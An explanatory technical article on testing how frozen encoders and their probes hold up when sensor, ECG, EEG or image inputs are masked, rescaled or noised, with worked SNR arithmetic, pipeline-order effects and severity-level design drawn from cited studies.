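# Testing how learned representations hold up under masking, amplitude scaling and Gaussian jitter

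## What a corruption test of a learned representation measures

Many machine-learning systems work in two stages. An encoder turns a raw input, such as a photograph, a recording or motion-sensor data, into a fixed-length vector of numbers, called a representation or embedding. Smaller models then use that vector instead of the raw input. A corruption test damages the input by a known amount and measures how much the vector changes and how much worse the smaller models perform.

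Three simple kinds of damage affect sensor data. Masking removes part of the input at random, or replaces it with a fill value, much like a dropped radio packet. Amplitude scaling multiplies the input by a factor, as a wrongly set or drifting gain does. Jitter adds independent Gaussian noise to every sample. Engineers also use "jitter" to mean timing errors, which are a different fault.

### The encoder and the models that use its output

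A hypothetical wristband has an accelerometer that measures acceleration along three axes, 50 times a second. Its software cuts the recording into ten-second windows of 1,500 numbers each. An encoder maps each window to a vector of 128 numbers, and a small classifier assigns the vector to one of five activities: sitting, walking, running, cycling or climbing stairs. The encoder is frozen, meaning that its weights no longer change, and the developers fitted only the classifier to labelled examples.

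In *Variable Input Masked Autoencoders for Wrist-Worn Accelerometry*, Haresamudram, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder without activity labels on roughly a week of wrist data from each of about 16,000 people. They froze the encoder and fitted a single linear layer for each of eight labelled datasets, with data windows ranging from one second for hand gestures to ten seconds for daily activities. Their medium-sized encoder's macro-F1 (a score averaged over classes, where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.91 on the easiest dataset down to 0.46 on Capture-24, which was recorded in everyday life.

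A linear layer used this way is a probe, a simple classifier fitted on frozen representations to show what information they hold. The probe must be simple because a large classifier could make up for a poor representation, and the score would then be a poor measure of the encoder. The choice among simple probes also affects the result. In *Breaking Feature Collapse in Self-Supervised Time Series Encoders*, Turgut and Rueckert (2026) used three. The first assigns an input to the class whose average, taken over five labelled examples, is nearest. The second assigns it to the most common class among the five nearest training examples, and the third is a logistic regression. When they added the same mild noise to the test data of 23 datasets, the average accuracy of their encoder, OTISv2, fell by 3.2, 4.3 and 3.8 percentage points respectively.

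### Why the test looks at both the vector and the task

The wristband's maker may later want a fall detector and a sleep tracker, and will probably build both on the same 128 numbers. Activity accuracy under noise is weak evidence of how either would perform. Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026), in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, call this concentration risk, because once one general model replaces many bespoke ones, its faults reach every application built on it. They were writing about forecasting models, but their reasoning applies to encoders with little change.

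Turgut and Rueckert's noise test shows how unevenly such a fault can affect different datasets. On clean data, with the five-example probe, OTISv2 beat a much larger predecessor by 60.0% to 58.7%. Under noise, OTISv2 dropped to 56.8%, while the predecessor's score barely changed. Three of the 23 datasets accounted for 85% of OTISv2's additional relative loss, so a team testing on one of the other 20 could easily have missed the problem.

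Drift, the distance between the clean and the corrupted representation of one input, needs neither labels nor a task, which makes it a natural thing to measure when the future tasks are unknown. It is a poor substitute for task accuracy, though, and a little algebra shows why. Write z for the clean vector and z′ for the corrupted one. A linear classifier gives each activity a score, w · z plus a constant, and picks the highest. Corruption therefore changes the lead of walking over sitting by

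(w_walk − w_sit) · (z′ − z).

Only the part of the drift that lies along w_walk − w_sit changes walking's lead over sitting. With five activities, the differences between the weight vectors span at most four dimensions. The representation can move any distance in the remaining 124 without changing the predicted activity, though a fall detector fitted to the same representations might depend on those 124. A short move along one of the four can change the prediction for a window that was already close to a boundary. The lead can change by at most the length of w_walk − w_sit times the length of the drift.

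Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, measured how far corruption moved an image's embedding and how much it changed a hazard score, using 2,000 road photographs. The encoder was CLIP, which places images and text in one space, and the hazard score was an image's similarity to the best-matching hazardous description minus its similarity to the best-matching safe one. Richards applied seven corruptions at five strengths each. The rank correlation between drift in the embedding and change in the hazard score was 0.71 for JPEG compression and 0.27 for occlusion. JPEG compression moved the embedding a good deal and reversed 10.8% of verdicts, while motion blur reversed 24.2%, more than its drift would suggest. The theoretical limit on how much the score could change for a given drift was very loose. Richards put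 its slope between 0.70 and 1.10, but the plotted data seemed to stay under a line with a slope of about 0.05 to 0.07, which suggests that most of the drift lay in directions with little bearing on hazard. A verdict counts as reversed if it differs from the verdict on the clean photograph, which may itself have been wrong.

In the opposite case, the representation moves a lot but the answer stays the same. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports examples from models that answer questions about images. In one small model, pasting text onto the image cut the average cosine similarity between clean and altered representations to 0.87, against about 0.99 for shifting or cropping, but changed the answer in only 19% of trials. The text named an answer other than the model's own, and Wani and colleagues regard it as an injected instruction rather than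 visual damage. The result therefore shows that a representation can move a lot without the answer changing, but it is weak evidence about sensor noise. *W-JEPA* (2026), which studies wearable activity recognition, is closer to the wristband case. As noise increased, attention inside the encoder shifted towards fine detail in the signal while classification accuracy stayed largely intact. That result comes from a single training run and concerns attention weights, not the output vector.

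An encoder that outputs the same 128 numbers for every window has zero drift under any corruption but is useless. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) makes the general point for language models that internal consistency and fit to a task are logically independent, so a representation can be rigid but badly organised for the task, or well organised but fragile.

### Corruption, adversarial perturbation and distribution shift

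Corruption, in the sense used here, leaves the correct answer unchanged, and nobody has chosen it to fool the model. A person who is walking is still walking when the wristband loses a tenth of its samples. An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone has searched for because it causes an error. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, state the difference as one between an average and a worst case. For a classifier f, an input x and its correct label y:

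- Corruption robustness is the average, over corruptions c weighted by how often they occur, of the probability that f(c(x)) = y.
- Adversarial robustness is the lowest probability that f(x + δ) = y for any added change δ smaller than a set budget.

An adversarial perturbation can change a score far more than random jitter of the same size. Suppose a score depends linearly on the wristband's 1,500 inputs, with a weight vector of length 1. Jitter with standard deviation 0.1 has a total length of about 0.1 × √1500, or 3.9, but its direction is random, so it typically changes the score by only about 0.1. An attacker can align a perturbation of the same length with the weights and change the score by 3.9, or 39 times as much. Real encoders are not linear, but the example shows that a representation that withstands jitter may not withstand an attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that adversarial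 work became so popular that many papers use "robustness" to mean only adversarial robustness.

Natural distribution shift is a change in where the data come from, such as new wearers, a hospital ward instead of an office, or a different sensor chip. The shifted recordings have no clean versions to compare against, so nobody can compute drift, and several things usually change at once. A corruption test avoids both problems by comparing each input with a corrupted copy of itself. PhysioNet's *Noise stress testing*, a guide for developers of software that analyses electrocardiograms (ECGs), gives the same reason for adding noise to clean recordings. In ordinary recordings, it is difficult or impossible to separate the effect of the noise from the difficulty of the underlying signal. When the same program analyses the clean and noisy versions, the difference between its results is due to the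 noise.

Adding noise to a recording makes the test less realistic. PhysioNet acknowledges that not all real noise is additive and that the added noise may not resemble what clinics encounter. It responds that most of the troublesome noise is additive, and that its own noise came from real electrodes, placed on the limbs of active volunteers where the heartbeat did not show in the recording. The second response does not apply to Gaussian jitter, which comes from a random number generator rather than a sensor on a person's body.

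A wristband test will often involve both shift and corruption. Haresamudram and colleagues kept their test participants out of the training data, so their clean scores already include any accuracy lost on unfamiliar people. A corruption test on such a split measures the further loss. It cannot find faults that appear on uncorrupted inputs, a limit that Jander and colleagues stress. Using uncorrupted synthetic series with known properties, they found that two widely used forecasting models overestimated how long patterns persist.

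### Signal-to-noise ratio

Engineers usually express the strength of added noise as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

SNR = 10 log10 (signal power ÷ noise power).

For a signal with a mean of zero, power is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the signal has a standard deviation of 1, the conversion is short:

| Standard deviation of noise | Noise power | Signal power ÷ noise power | SNR |
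|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 | 20 dB |
| 0.316 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 dB |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 dB |

Each 10 dB drop in signal-to-noise ratio multiplies the noise power by ten and its amplitude by about 3.16. A 6 dB drop roughly doubles the noise amplitude. Below 0 dB, the noise has more power than the signal. Turgut and Rueckert's test used noise with 5% of each channel's standard deviation, or 26 dB, which is weaker than the noise in any row of the table. OTISv2 lost three to four points at that level.

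An accelerometer registers gravity even at rest, and including that constant in the signal power makes the SNR look better than it is for movement. The SNR also depends on what the wearer is doing. Suppose the sensor's own noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. The SNR is 28 dB during a run, if the movement has a standard deviation of 0.5 g, but 0 dB when the wearer sits almost still and that standard deviation falls to 0.02 g.

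### A short history

Corruption testing is older than learned encoders. In 1984 Moody, Muldrow and Mark described a noise stress test for arrhythmia detectors, programs that flag irregular heartbeats. PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database* still distributes recordings made for it, at signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) from 24 dB down to −6 dB in steps of 6 dB. The beat labels come from the clean originals, so they stay correct even where the trace is too noisy to read by eye. Speech researchers built similar tests, including Hirsch and Pearce's Aurora framework (2000), which mixed noise into speech at a range of SNRs. *Experimental Framework for the Performance Evaluation of Speech Recognition Front-ends* (Hirsch, 2001) set out experiments with a 5,000-word vocabulary to compare feature extraction methods as well as complete recognisers, a distinction close to the one between representation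 and task. Researchers also used corruption in training. Networks that learn to remove noise date back to 1987, and Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, used denoising to learn representations. They set a random share of each input to zero and trained a network to restore the original, on the hypothesis that a partly destroyed input should yield almost the same representation as an intact one. Graded image benchmarks followed in 2019 with Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five severity levels each.

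### The steps of a test

For the wristband, the work runs in this order:

1. Freeze the encoder together with its preprocessing, and set aside recordings from people who contributed nothing to training.
2. Write each corruption as a function with a strength setting and a random seed.
3. Fix the severity levels, from light to severe, before looking at any results.
4. Fit the activity classifier on clean training windows and record its accuracy on clean test windows.
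5. Corrupt the test windows at every level and leave the training windows alone. Anyone comparing several encoders should give them all the same damaged windows, as Turgut and Rueckert did.
6. Compute the drift for each window, then run the unchanged classifier on the corrupted representation.
7. Plot drift and accuracy against severity, with a separate response curve for each corruption.
8. If accuracy falls too early, retrain the encoder, for instance with a consistency constraint (a training term that penalises differences between the outputs for two versions of one input), and repeat the test from step 4.
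9. Set the curves against the operational profile, meaning how often each kind and severity of damage occurs on real wrists, before drawing any conclusion about the device.

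## Writing the three corruptions: masking, amplitude scaling and jitter

Write x_c(t) for sample t of channel c in a clean window. The wristband has three channels, one per axis, with 500 samples each. In this notation each corruption takes one line:

- Masking: x′_c(t) = m_c(t) · x_c(t) + (1 − m_c(t)) · v_c(t). The mask m is 1 where a sample survives and 0 where it is missing, and v is the fill value.
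- Amplitude scaling: x′_c(t) = g_c · x_c(t), where g is the gain.
- Jitter: x′_c(t) = x_c(t) + ε_c(t), where each ε is a draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

*BEDTime* (2025), a benchmark for models that describe time series in words, uses all three corruptions. It masks between 5% and 75% of each series, multiplies every value by one of five constants, and adds noise at nine strengths. The formulas leave most decisions open, so two tests labeled "25% masking" may differ greatly.

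Many of the published formulas come from data augmentation, in which researchers distort training examples so that a model generalises better. *An Empirical Survey of Data Augmentation for Time Series Classification* (2020) defines jitter as above and notes that researchers have used it mostly on sensor data. An augmentation only has to help training, but a test corruption should also resemble a particular sensor fault. Jitter usually stands for electronic noise. *Sensor-Specific Transformer (PatchTST) Ensembles with Test-Matched Augmentation* (2025), on wearable accelerometers, names thermal noise and noise in the analogue-to-digital converter. Amplitude scaling can also stand for a calibration error, and masking for a loose contact.

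Function names don't reliably describe what the code does. In *TRACE*, a method for recordings of nerve cells, Schmors, Gonschorek and colleagues (2025) describe two kinds of "jittering" that add no noise. "Amplitude jittering" multiplies the whole signal by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3, and "temporal jittering" shifts it by up to three time steps.

### Which samples go missing

Suppose the wristband loses 25% of a ten-second window. If each sample goes missing independently, the average gap lasts 1.33 samples, or 27 milliseconds. If the loss is a single block, it lasts 2.5 seconds and removes about five steps of an ordinary walk. A dropped packet falls between these cases because it removes a run of neighbouring samples. It also removes all three axes at once, so the mask should be the same for every axis. With independent masks, at least one axis survives at 98% of instants, which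 makes the test much easier than a real packet loss.

When whole channels are masked at random, the number removed varies between windows. With three axes and an independent 25% chance of losing each, 42% of windows lose no channels and 1.6% lose all three. An average over these windows mixes intact inputs with empty ones. It is better to remove the same number of channels from every window and report that number.

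### The fill value

Missing samples are usually replaced with zeros. In raw accelerometer data, however, all three axes read zero only in free fall, because of gravity. A fall detector built on the wristband's encoder could therefore raise an alarm because of the fill value rather than the missing data.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) showed that blacking out parts of a photograph skews a classifier's predictions towards unrelated classes and hinders its use of the parts that remain. Image researchers call this missingness bias. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, which labels a photograph a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling whichever regions are missing. The textbook adds that scattered random holes can change the output more than orderly ones because the holes form a pattern of their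 own, and that filling them with a mean or any other fixed value does not necessarily remove information.

There are several alternatives to a raw zero:

- The channel's mean avoids the free-fall problem, but a long run of identical values is still something a working sensor never produces.
- Linear interpolation suits short gaps. For a 2 Hz movement sampled 50 times a second, it recovers a single missing sample to within about 3% of the movement's amplitude. Across a half-second gap it draws a nearly straight line through a whole step.
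- An explicit "not a number" marker, NaN, is what *BEDTime* uses. A language model can read it as text. In an ordinary numerical encoder, one NaN spreads through the arithmetic until the whole output is NaN.
- Some encoders can leave the missing part out altogether. A transformer cuts its input into patches and turns each into a token, and it can run on the tokens that remain.

Leaving out masked tokens works well on images. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows masked photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong but vision transformers get right when the masked tokens are removed. Because both the architecture and the treatment of masked regions change, we can't tell how much each contributes to the benefit. For sensors, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by testing the same models on brain recordings with channels either zeroed or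 removed.

Token removal needs gaps that match the patches. If the wristband's encoder used patches of 25 samples and 25% of samples were lost independently, removing every damaged patch would leave fewer than one patch in a thousand. Token removal therefore makes sense for lost packets or a dead channel, but is of little use for isolated missing samples.

A test of a deployed system should fill gaps the way the product's own software does. If the software interpolates, the result describes the interpolation and the encoder together. A test of the encoder alone should try at least two ways of filling gaps, because a large difference between their results points to the fill rather than the loss of data. An encoder trained on inputs containing zeros, as the denoising autoencoders of Vincent and colleagues were, will tend to look better with zeros than with any other fill.

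### One gain or several

A single gain for all channels models a wrong setting in a shared amplifier, while separate gains model calibration errors in individual sensors. *LEAVES* (2022) draws a separate gain for each channel from a Gaussian distribution centered on 1. On an accelerometer, separate gains can also change the apparent direction of gravity. If gravity falls equally on two axes and their gains are 1.1 and 0.9, its apparent direction moves from 45° to about 39°, as though the wearer had turned the wrist by about 6°.

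At a high severity, such as a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2% of Gaussian scaling factors are negative. These invert the trace, which is a wiring fault rather than a gain error. A test with fixed severity levels can avoid this by using fixed gains, in pairs such as 0.5 and 2. An engineer would call those equal and opposite errors, but halving a signal of power 1 adds an error of power 0.25, while doubling it adds an error of power 1.

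Gain can also drift within a window. *LEAVES* describes magnitude warping, which draws a few random gains for each channel and joins them with a smooth curve. A real gain error usually occurs before the converter digitises the signal, so the converter's range limits what the device can record. If a converter records up to 8 g and a runner's wrist peaks at 5 g, a gain of 2 flattens every peak above 4 g. Multiplying the stored numbers by 2 reproduces the gain but not the flattening, so a severe setting also needs a clipping step.

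### What kind of noise

The jitter formula describes white noise, which spreads its power evenly over all frequencies, from 0 to 25 Hz at 50 samples a second. If the movements of interest lie below 5 Hz, only a fifth of the noise power overlaps with them, and a low-pass filter can remove the rest, which raises the SNR by 7 dB. Coloured noise concentrates its power in part of the range. If it lies wholly below 5 Hz, the filter will not remove it, even though its nominal SNR can be the same as that of white noise. Schmors and colleagues drew noise from the covariance of the data. Such noise fluctuates over time much as the signal does, so no simple filter can separate the two.

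Whether channels share their noise matters just as much. An encoder that averages over C channels reduces independent noise by a factor of √C but does not reduce noise that all channels share. Subtracting one channel from another cancels shared noise but increases independent noise by a factor of √2. Amplifier noise is mostly independent between channels, while mains hum and movement of the whole device are largely shared.

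Adding noise to a single channel tests whether one bad channel spoils the others when a model mixes information between them. In *Decentralized Attention Fails Centralized Signals*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to only the last of the 15 channels in a heart dataset, raising its standard deviation from 0 to 20. Standard attention, the mixing step in a transformer, was much more sensitive than their replacement for it. However, they describe adding the noise during training, so the result does not show how a frozen encoder would respond.

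The unit of σ also needs stating. *EIDOS* (2026), a forecasting paper, sets σ to between 0.2 and 0.8 times each series' own standard deviation, which makes datasets with different units comparable. But a sleeping person's recording varies little, so noise scaled this way would almost vanish, while the sensor's own noise does not. A fixed σ in g therefore imitates sensor noise more closely.

### Three errors of the same size

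Take a signal with mean zero and power 1, and damage it in three ways: add jitter with a standard deviation of 0.5, set a random 25% of the samples to zero, or apply a gain of 0.5. The power of the error, meaning the average squared difference from the clean signal, is

- 0.5² = 0.25 for the jitter,
- 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 for the masking, since the error equals the signal itself wherever a sample is missing,
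- (1 − 0.5)² × 1 = 0.25 for the gain.

Each corruption therefore has a nominal SNR of 10 log10(1 ÷ 0.25), or 6 dB. All three would sit at the same point on an SNR axis, although they damage the signal in very different ways. Multiplying by 2 completely reverses the amplitude scaling. Masking leaves 75% of the samples unchanged and destroys the rest. Jitter alters every sample, and although smoothing can reduce it, nothing recovers the original values.

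Suppose the pipeline standardises each window before it reaches the encoder, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The table gives expected values for a long window.

| | Gain of 0.5 | 25% set to zero | Jitter of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error power before standardisation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation of the damaged signal | 0.5 | 0.866 | 1.118 |
| Factor that standardisation applies | 2 | 1.155 | 0.894 |
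| Error power after standardisation | 0 | 0.268 | 0.211 |
| Samples exactly right afterwards | all | none | none |

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the gain error. An encoder placed after this step will show zero drift at every gain because of the division, not because of anything it has learned. (Very small signals are an exception, because most code adds a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.) The masking error gets slightly worse. The zeros lower the standard deviation, so the division enlarges every surviving sample by 15%, and the 75% of samples that were exact no longer are. Jitter raises the standard deviation, so the division shrinks the underlying signal by 11%. The noise shrinks by the same factor, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays at 6 dB even though the total error is slightly smaller.

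The masking problem is easy to fix. If the software calculates the mean and standard deviation from only the unmasked samples and fills the gaps afterwards, those samples stay very close to their correct values.

Standardising before filling the masked samples matters more when the mean is far from zero. If a wrist axis registers gravity at 1 g, with movement of standard deviation 0.2 g on top, setting 25% of its raw samples to zero creates drops of about 1 g and raises the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.47 g. After standardisation, the movement is only 43% of its usual size, and the largest feature in the window is the jump between real samples and zeros. A team running this test might well conclude that its encoder cannot tolerate missing data, when most of the damage came from filling before standardising.

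This assumes that each channel of each window is normalized with its own mean and standard deviation. If the pipeline rescales the three axes together, a gain cancels only if it is the same on all three. If it uses constants fixed from the training set, no gain cancels. A gain that drifts within the window does not cancel in any of these cases, because each channel is divided by a single number across the whole window.

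### Where the corruption enters the pipeline

Applying the same corruption to the raw recording, after filtering, or after standardisation gives three different tests. *EIDOS* adds noise first, then normalises using the statistics of the noisy series. At the strongest noise setting, 0.8, this shrinks the original signal to 78% of its normal size, whereas adding the same noise after normalisation would leave it at full size. *UniFault* (Eldele, Ragab and colleagues, 2025) first rescales vibration recordings from machine bearings to a fixed range, then multiplies them by random gains and adds noise during training. Because the gains come after the rescaling, they reach the encoder.

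A heart study shows how much a result can depend on where in the pipeline the corruption is applied. In *TRACE* (unrelated to the nerve-cell method), Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026) built an encoder for 12-lead electrocardiograms. They preprocessed each recording with a high-pass filter, which removes frequencies below about 0.5 Hz, and then standardised every lead. After both steps, they applied three corruptions to the test recordings: independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2 in every lead, a slow 0.2 Hz wave of amplitude 1 added identically to all leads to imitate the effect of breathing, and two randomly chosen leads set to zero. Because each standardised lead has a standard deviation of 1, the signal-to-noise ratio is 14 dB for the Gaussian noise and 3 dB for the slow wave.

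On PTB-XL, a large clinical collection, macro-F1 in percent came out as follows for their model and two larger pretrained encoders, each with a linear probe:

| | Clean | Noise | Slow drift | Two leads at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 72.6 | 72.1 | 52.1 | 67.3 |
| ECGFounder | 71.2 | 67.9 | 66.5 | 67.2 |
| HeartLang | 68.8 | 67.6 | 21.8 | 55.2 |

Drift looks like by far the worst danger for two of the three encoders, but Jia and colleagues describe this condition as one that bypasses the high-pass filter, which exists to remove this kind of wave. The fourth-order filter runs forwards and then backwards over the recording, which should reduce a 0.2 Hz wave to roughly 1/1,500 of its amplitude, apart from disturbances at the ends of the window. If the drift had been added to the raw signal, very little of it would have reached the encoder. The figures are therefore informative about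 a hospital whose export software skips the filter, and about which encoders depend on the filter, but they don't estimate what breathing does to the full system.

The other two conditions are similarly unlike the physical faults they simulate. One adds an identical wave to every lead of a 12-lead recording. No real disturbance can do this, because three of the limb leads (aVR, aVL and aVF) always sum to zero and so cannot all rise together. The other silences two leads at random, whereas a loose arm electrode disturbs several leads at once because the device calculates its twelve leads from ten electrodes.

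Corrupting the raw recording tests the whole product, including its preprocessing, while corrupting the encoder's direct input tests only the encoder. Researchers should report which input they corrupted. If the two tests give widely different results, the preprocessing is protecting the encoder from the corruption.

### A library that starts from the faults

Mohammadi and Zarei (2026), in *RobustSeiz*, worked in the other direction, from a list of things that go wrong in a clinic to a formula for each. Their software audits programs that detect epileptic seizures in an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. It damages the recording as acquired, before any of the detector's own preprocessing. The main non-adversarial entries are these:

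| Clinical cause | Operation | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Detached or bridged electrode | Set every channel that uses it to zero | Two temporal or two occipital electrodes |
| Poor or drying contact | Add noise below 1 Hz | Peaks of 50, 100 and 200 µV |
| Sweat, movement, polarisation | Add slow baseline drift | 0.2 Hz wave of 50 µV; two irregular forms |
| Amplifier and environment | Add white Gaussian noise | 50, 20, 5, 2 and 0 dB |
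| Power lines | Add a 60 Hz wave | 0.1, 0.5 and 1 times the channel's RMS |
| Electrode pops | Add isolated spikes of 4 times the RMS | 0.05%, 0.5% and 1% of samples |
| Coarse converter | Round the values, with clipping in one setting | 5, 10 and 12 bits |

RMS, the root mean square, is the square root of a channel's power. Further entries change filters and sampling rates, bringing the total to 30. Six adversarial settings fall outside corruption as defined here. Mohammadi and Zarei acknowledge that the numbers come from knowledge of the field rather than from measured artefacts, so the corruptions are tied more firmly to a cause than to a realistic strength.

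Some detectors need channels that are differences between neighbouring electrodes, such as F7 minus T3. To simulate losing T3 in a recording with one channel per electrode, the library sets T3 to zero before calculating the differences. F7 minus T3 then becomes F7, and T3 minus T5 becomes minus T5, as with a flat electrode in a real recording. Zeroing the two difference channels instead would also have erased F7 and T5 from them.

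The library has no gain setting, but one of its noise settings turned into a gain error on its own. Two of the four detectors, SeizureTransformer and EEGNet, standardise each channel over the whole recording. Slow contact noise inflates the standard deviation, so the division shrinks the brain signal by

g = 1 ÷ √(1 + noise power ÷ signal power),

which is the formula behind the factor of 0.894 in the jitter example. With noise peaks of 200 µV, the median g was 0.27 for SeizureTransformer and 0.15 for EEGNet. The share of seizures detected in the large Temple University collection fell from 57% to 6% and from 58% to 3%. False alarms fell too, to 4% of their usual rate, so staff on a ward would have noticed only that the system had become quieter. Shrinkage cannot be the whole story, since EventNet, which does not standardise at all, went from 64% to 24%.

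Mohammadi and Zarei suggest filtering before standardising, or using a measure of spread that resists outliers. Their figures give some reason to doubt that either would work. EEGNet already filters first, to between 0.5 and 40 Hz, yet had the smaller g at every strength, presumably because noise between 0.5 and 1 Hz passes the filter. Outlier-resistant measures help against occasional spikes, but this noise runs through the whole recording. Their third suggestion, to standardise each window separately, would at least confine the damage to the windows where the noise occurs.

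The slow 0.2 Hz wave provides a contrast with the heart study, which used the same frequency. Here the wave was added before the filters, and it materially harmed only EEGWaveNet, whose F1 fell by 0.10 on the Temple data. EEGWaveNet is also the only one of the three filtered detectors without a high-pass stage. This pattern is what we would expect if the filter's position decides the outcome, although EventNet was unharmed despite having no filter. The two studies' numbers are not comparable because their signals and corruption strengths differ.

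### Combining corruptions

Real faults occur together, so the order in which the corruptions are applied is part of the definition. For the earlier signal of power 1, with 25% masking and jitter of 0.5, adding the noise before masking leaves exact zeros in the gaps and gives a total error power of 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.44. Masking first lets the noise fill the gaps and gives an error power of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. More importantly, software that looks for runs of zeros will find the gaps in the first case but miss them in the second. Both orders occur in practice. A lost packet removes samples that already contained noise, whereas an amplifier with a loose contact keeps recording noise after the signal has gone.

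The order of gain and jitter also matters. Eldele and colleagues apply the gain first and then add the noise. For a signal with unit power, a gain of 0.5 followed by jitter with standard deviation 0.5 leaves signal and noise each with power 0.25, so the SNR is 0 dB. If the noise is added first, the gain shrinks it along with the signal and the SNR stays at 6 dB. Standardisation then cancels the gain completely. When the gain comes first, standardisation restores the overall size but not the lost 6 dB. Noise from the sensing element should be added before the gain, and noise from the electronics behind the amplifier should be added after it.

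The order of masking and filtering matters, because a filter applied after the mask spreads the edges of each gap over the neighbouring samples. A constant gain gives the same result before or after a linear filter.

For the wristband, a sensible order follows the path of the signal: sensor noise, gain, clipping and rounding in the converter, packet loss, and then the product's own gap filling, filters and standardisation. Schmors and colleagues apply each of their three distortions at random, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, so about a fifth of the examples get all three and 6% get none. That variety is useful in training, but in a test it would make a drop in accuracy hard to trace to a cause, so the test should apply each corruption alone before combining any.

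## Setting severity levels that match real degradation

Most corruption tests use three to five fixed strengths for each corruption, labelled from light to severe or from 1 to 5. A label such as "moderate" has no meaning until test designers define it. They can choose parameter values by judgement, calculate how far the damaged signal departs from the clean one, ask people how bad the damage looks, or measure real faults.

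### Levels set by parameter

ImageNet-C, the usual model for graded tests, defines its severity levels by chosen parameter values. Hendrycks and Dietterich drew its 15 corruptions from four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital. Each level fixes the parameters but leaves some details to chance, so the fog pattern varies between photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a fixed set partly to stop researchers from changing the test or reporting only the results that suit them. Preventing this is the main strength of fixed parameter levels, because two laboratories that run level 3 of the same code on the same photographs have run the same test.

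The weakness is that the parameters share no unit. Level 3 of JPEG compression is a quality setting, while level 3 of frost sets how a picture of ice is blended into the image. Because some corruptions are harder than others, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an older network, before averaging.

The same parameter setting can degrade one dataset more than another. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tests programs that search drone photographs for missing people, and sets the length of motion blur in proportion to the size of the frame. At the highest level, the blur is 100 pixels long in one dataset and 16 in the other. Most people are in the same range of pixel sizes in both, so the same level smears a person much further in the first. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026), which tests programs that count people in crowds, avoids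 this problem by tying several settings to the typical distance between neighbouring heads. Its strongest motion blur is a quarter of that distance, or 4.3 pixels in a typical image from the densest dataset and 8.7 in another. The wristband has the same problem, because a half-second gap removes one step of a walk but about one and a half steps of a run.

### Levels set by a similarity statistic

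A similarity statistic compares each damaged input with its clean original. For images, the simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). With pixel values between 0 and 1, it is

PSNR = 10 log10 (1 ÷ mean squared error).

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) resembles the ordinary SNR, except that its numerator is the square of the largest possible pixel value instead of the image's power. A lower PSNR means more damage.

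The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches instead of single pixels. For a clean patch a and a damaged patch b, with means m, variances v and covariance c, it is

SSIM = (2 m_a m_b + k1)(2c + k2) ÷ ((m_a² + m_b² + k1)(v_a + v_b + k2)).

The small constants k1 and k2 prevent division by zero, and the score for an image is the average over its patches. Identical images score 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a PSNR of 20 dB in any patch, but its effect on SSIM depends on the patch. With the usual constants, a textured patch whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2 scores about 0.89 after this noise is added, while a smooth patch of sky with a standard deviation of 0.02 scores about 0.15.

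Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, left the ImageNet-C levels as they were and measured how much damage each one does. Some of their average PSNRs, in decibels, for photographs from the COCO collection:

| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 28.1 | 26.7 | 24.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 15.8 | 10.6 |
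| Brightness | 21.7 | 12.9 | 9.4 |
| Fog | 13.9 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Frost | 12.4 | 9.7 | 9.8 |

At level 3, the squared error from frost is 50 times that from JPEG compression, and even the mildest frost produces more error than the harshest compression. The five levels also span different ranges, only 2 dB for fog but 12 dB for Gaussian noise. A model that copes with level 3 compression but not level 3 frost may therefore not be especially sensitive to frost.

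An obvious remedy is to choose parameters that make the statistic equal. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, tried this for image classifiers that score a list of named concepts before choosing a class. They took four corruptions from ImageNet-C and wrote six of their own to imitate sensor faults, such as dead pixels and lost scan lines. For each level of each corruption, they averaged PSNR and SSIM over 500 photographs. They aimed for a PSNR near 25 dB at level 1, and for 12 to 14 dB with an SSIM of 0.30 to 0.40 at level 5.

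On ImageNet, only two of the six new corruptions fell within both target ranges at level 5. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, had an SSIM of 0.14. Patch masking, which hides one large region, had an SSIM of 0.67. The patch covers 30% of the picture and SSIM is 1 almost everywhere else, so the average could hardly be much lower. Reaching 0.40 would take a patch over roughly 60% of the picture, which would push the PSNR well below its target. Adjusting one parameter can't meet both the SSIM and PSNR targets when the corruptions do different kinds of damage.

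The four borrowed corruptions kept their original levels, so JPEG compression at level 5 has about the same PSNR (24.7 dB) as patch masking at level 1 (24.6 dB).

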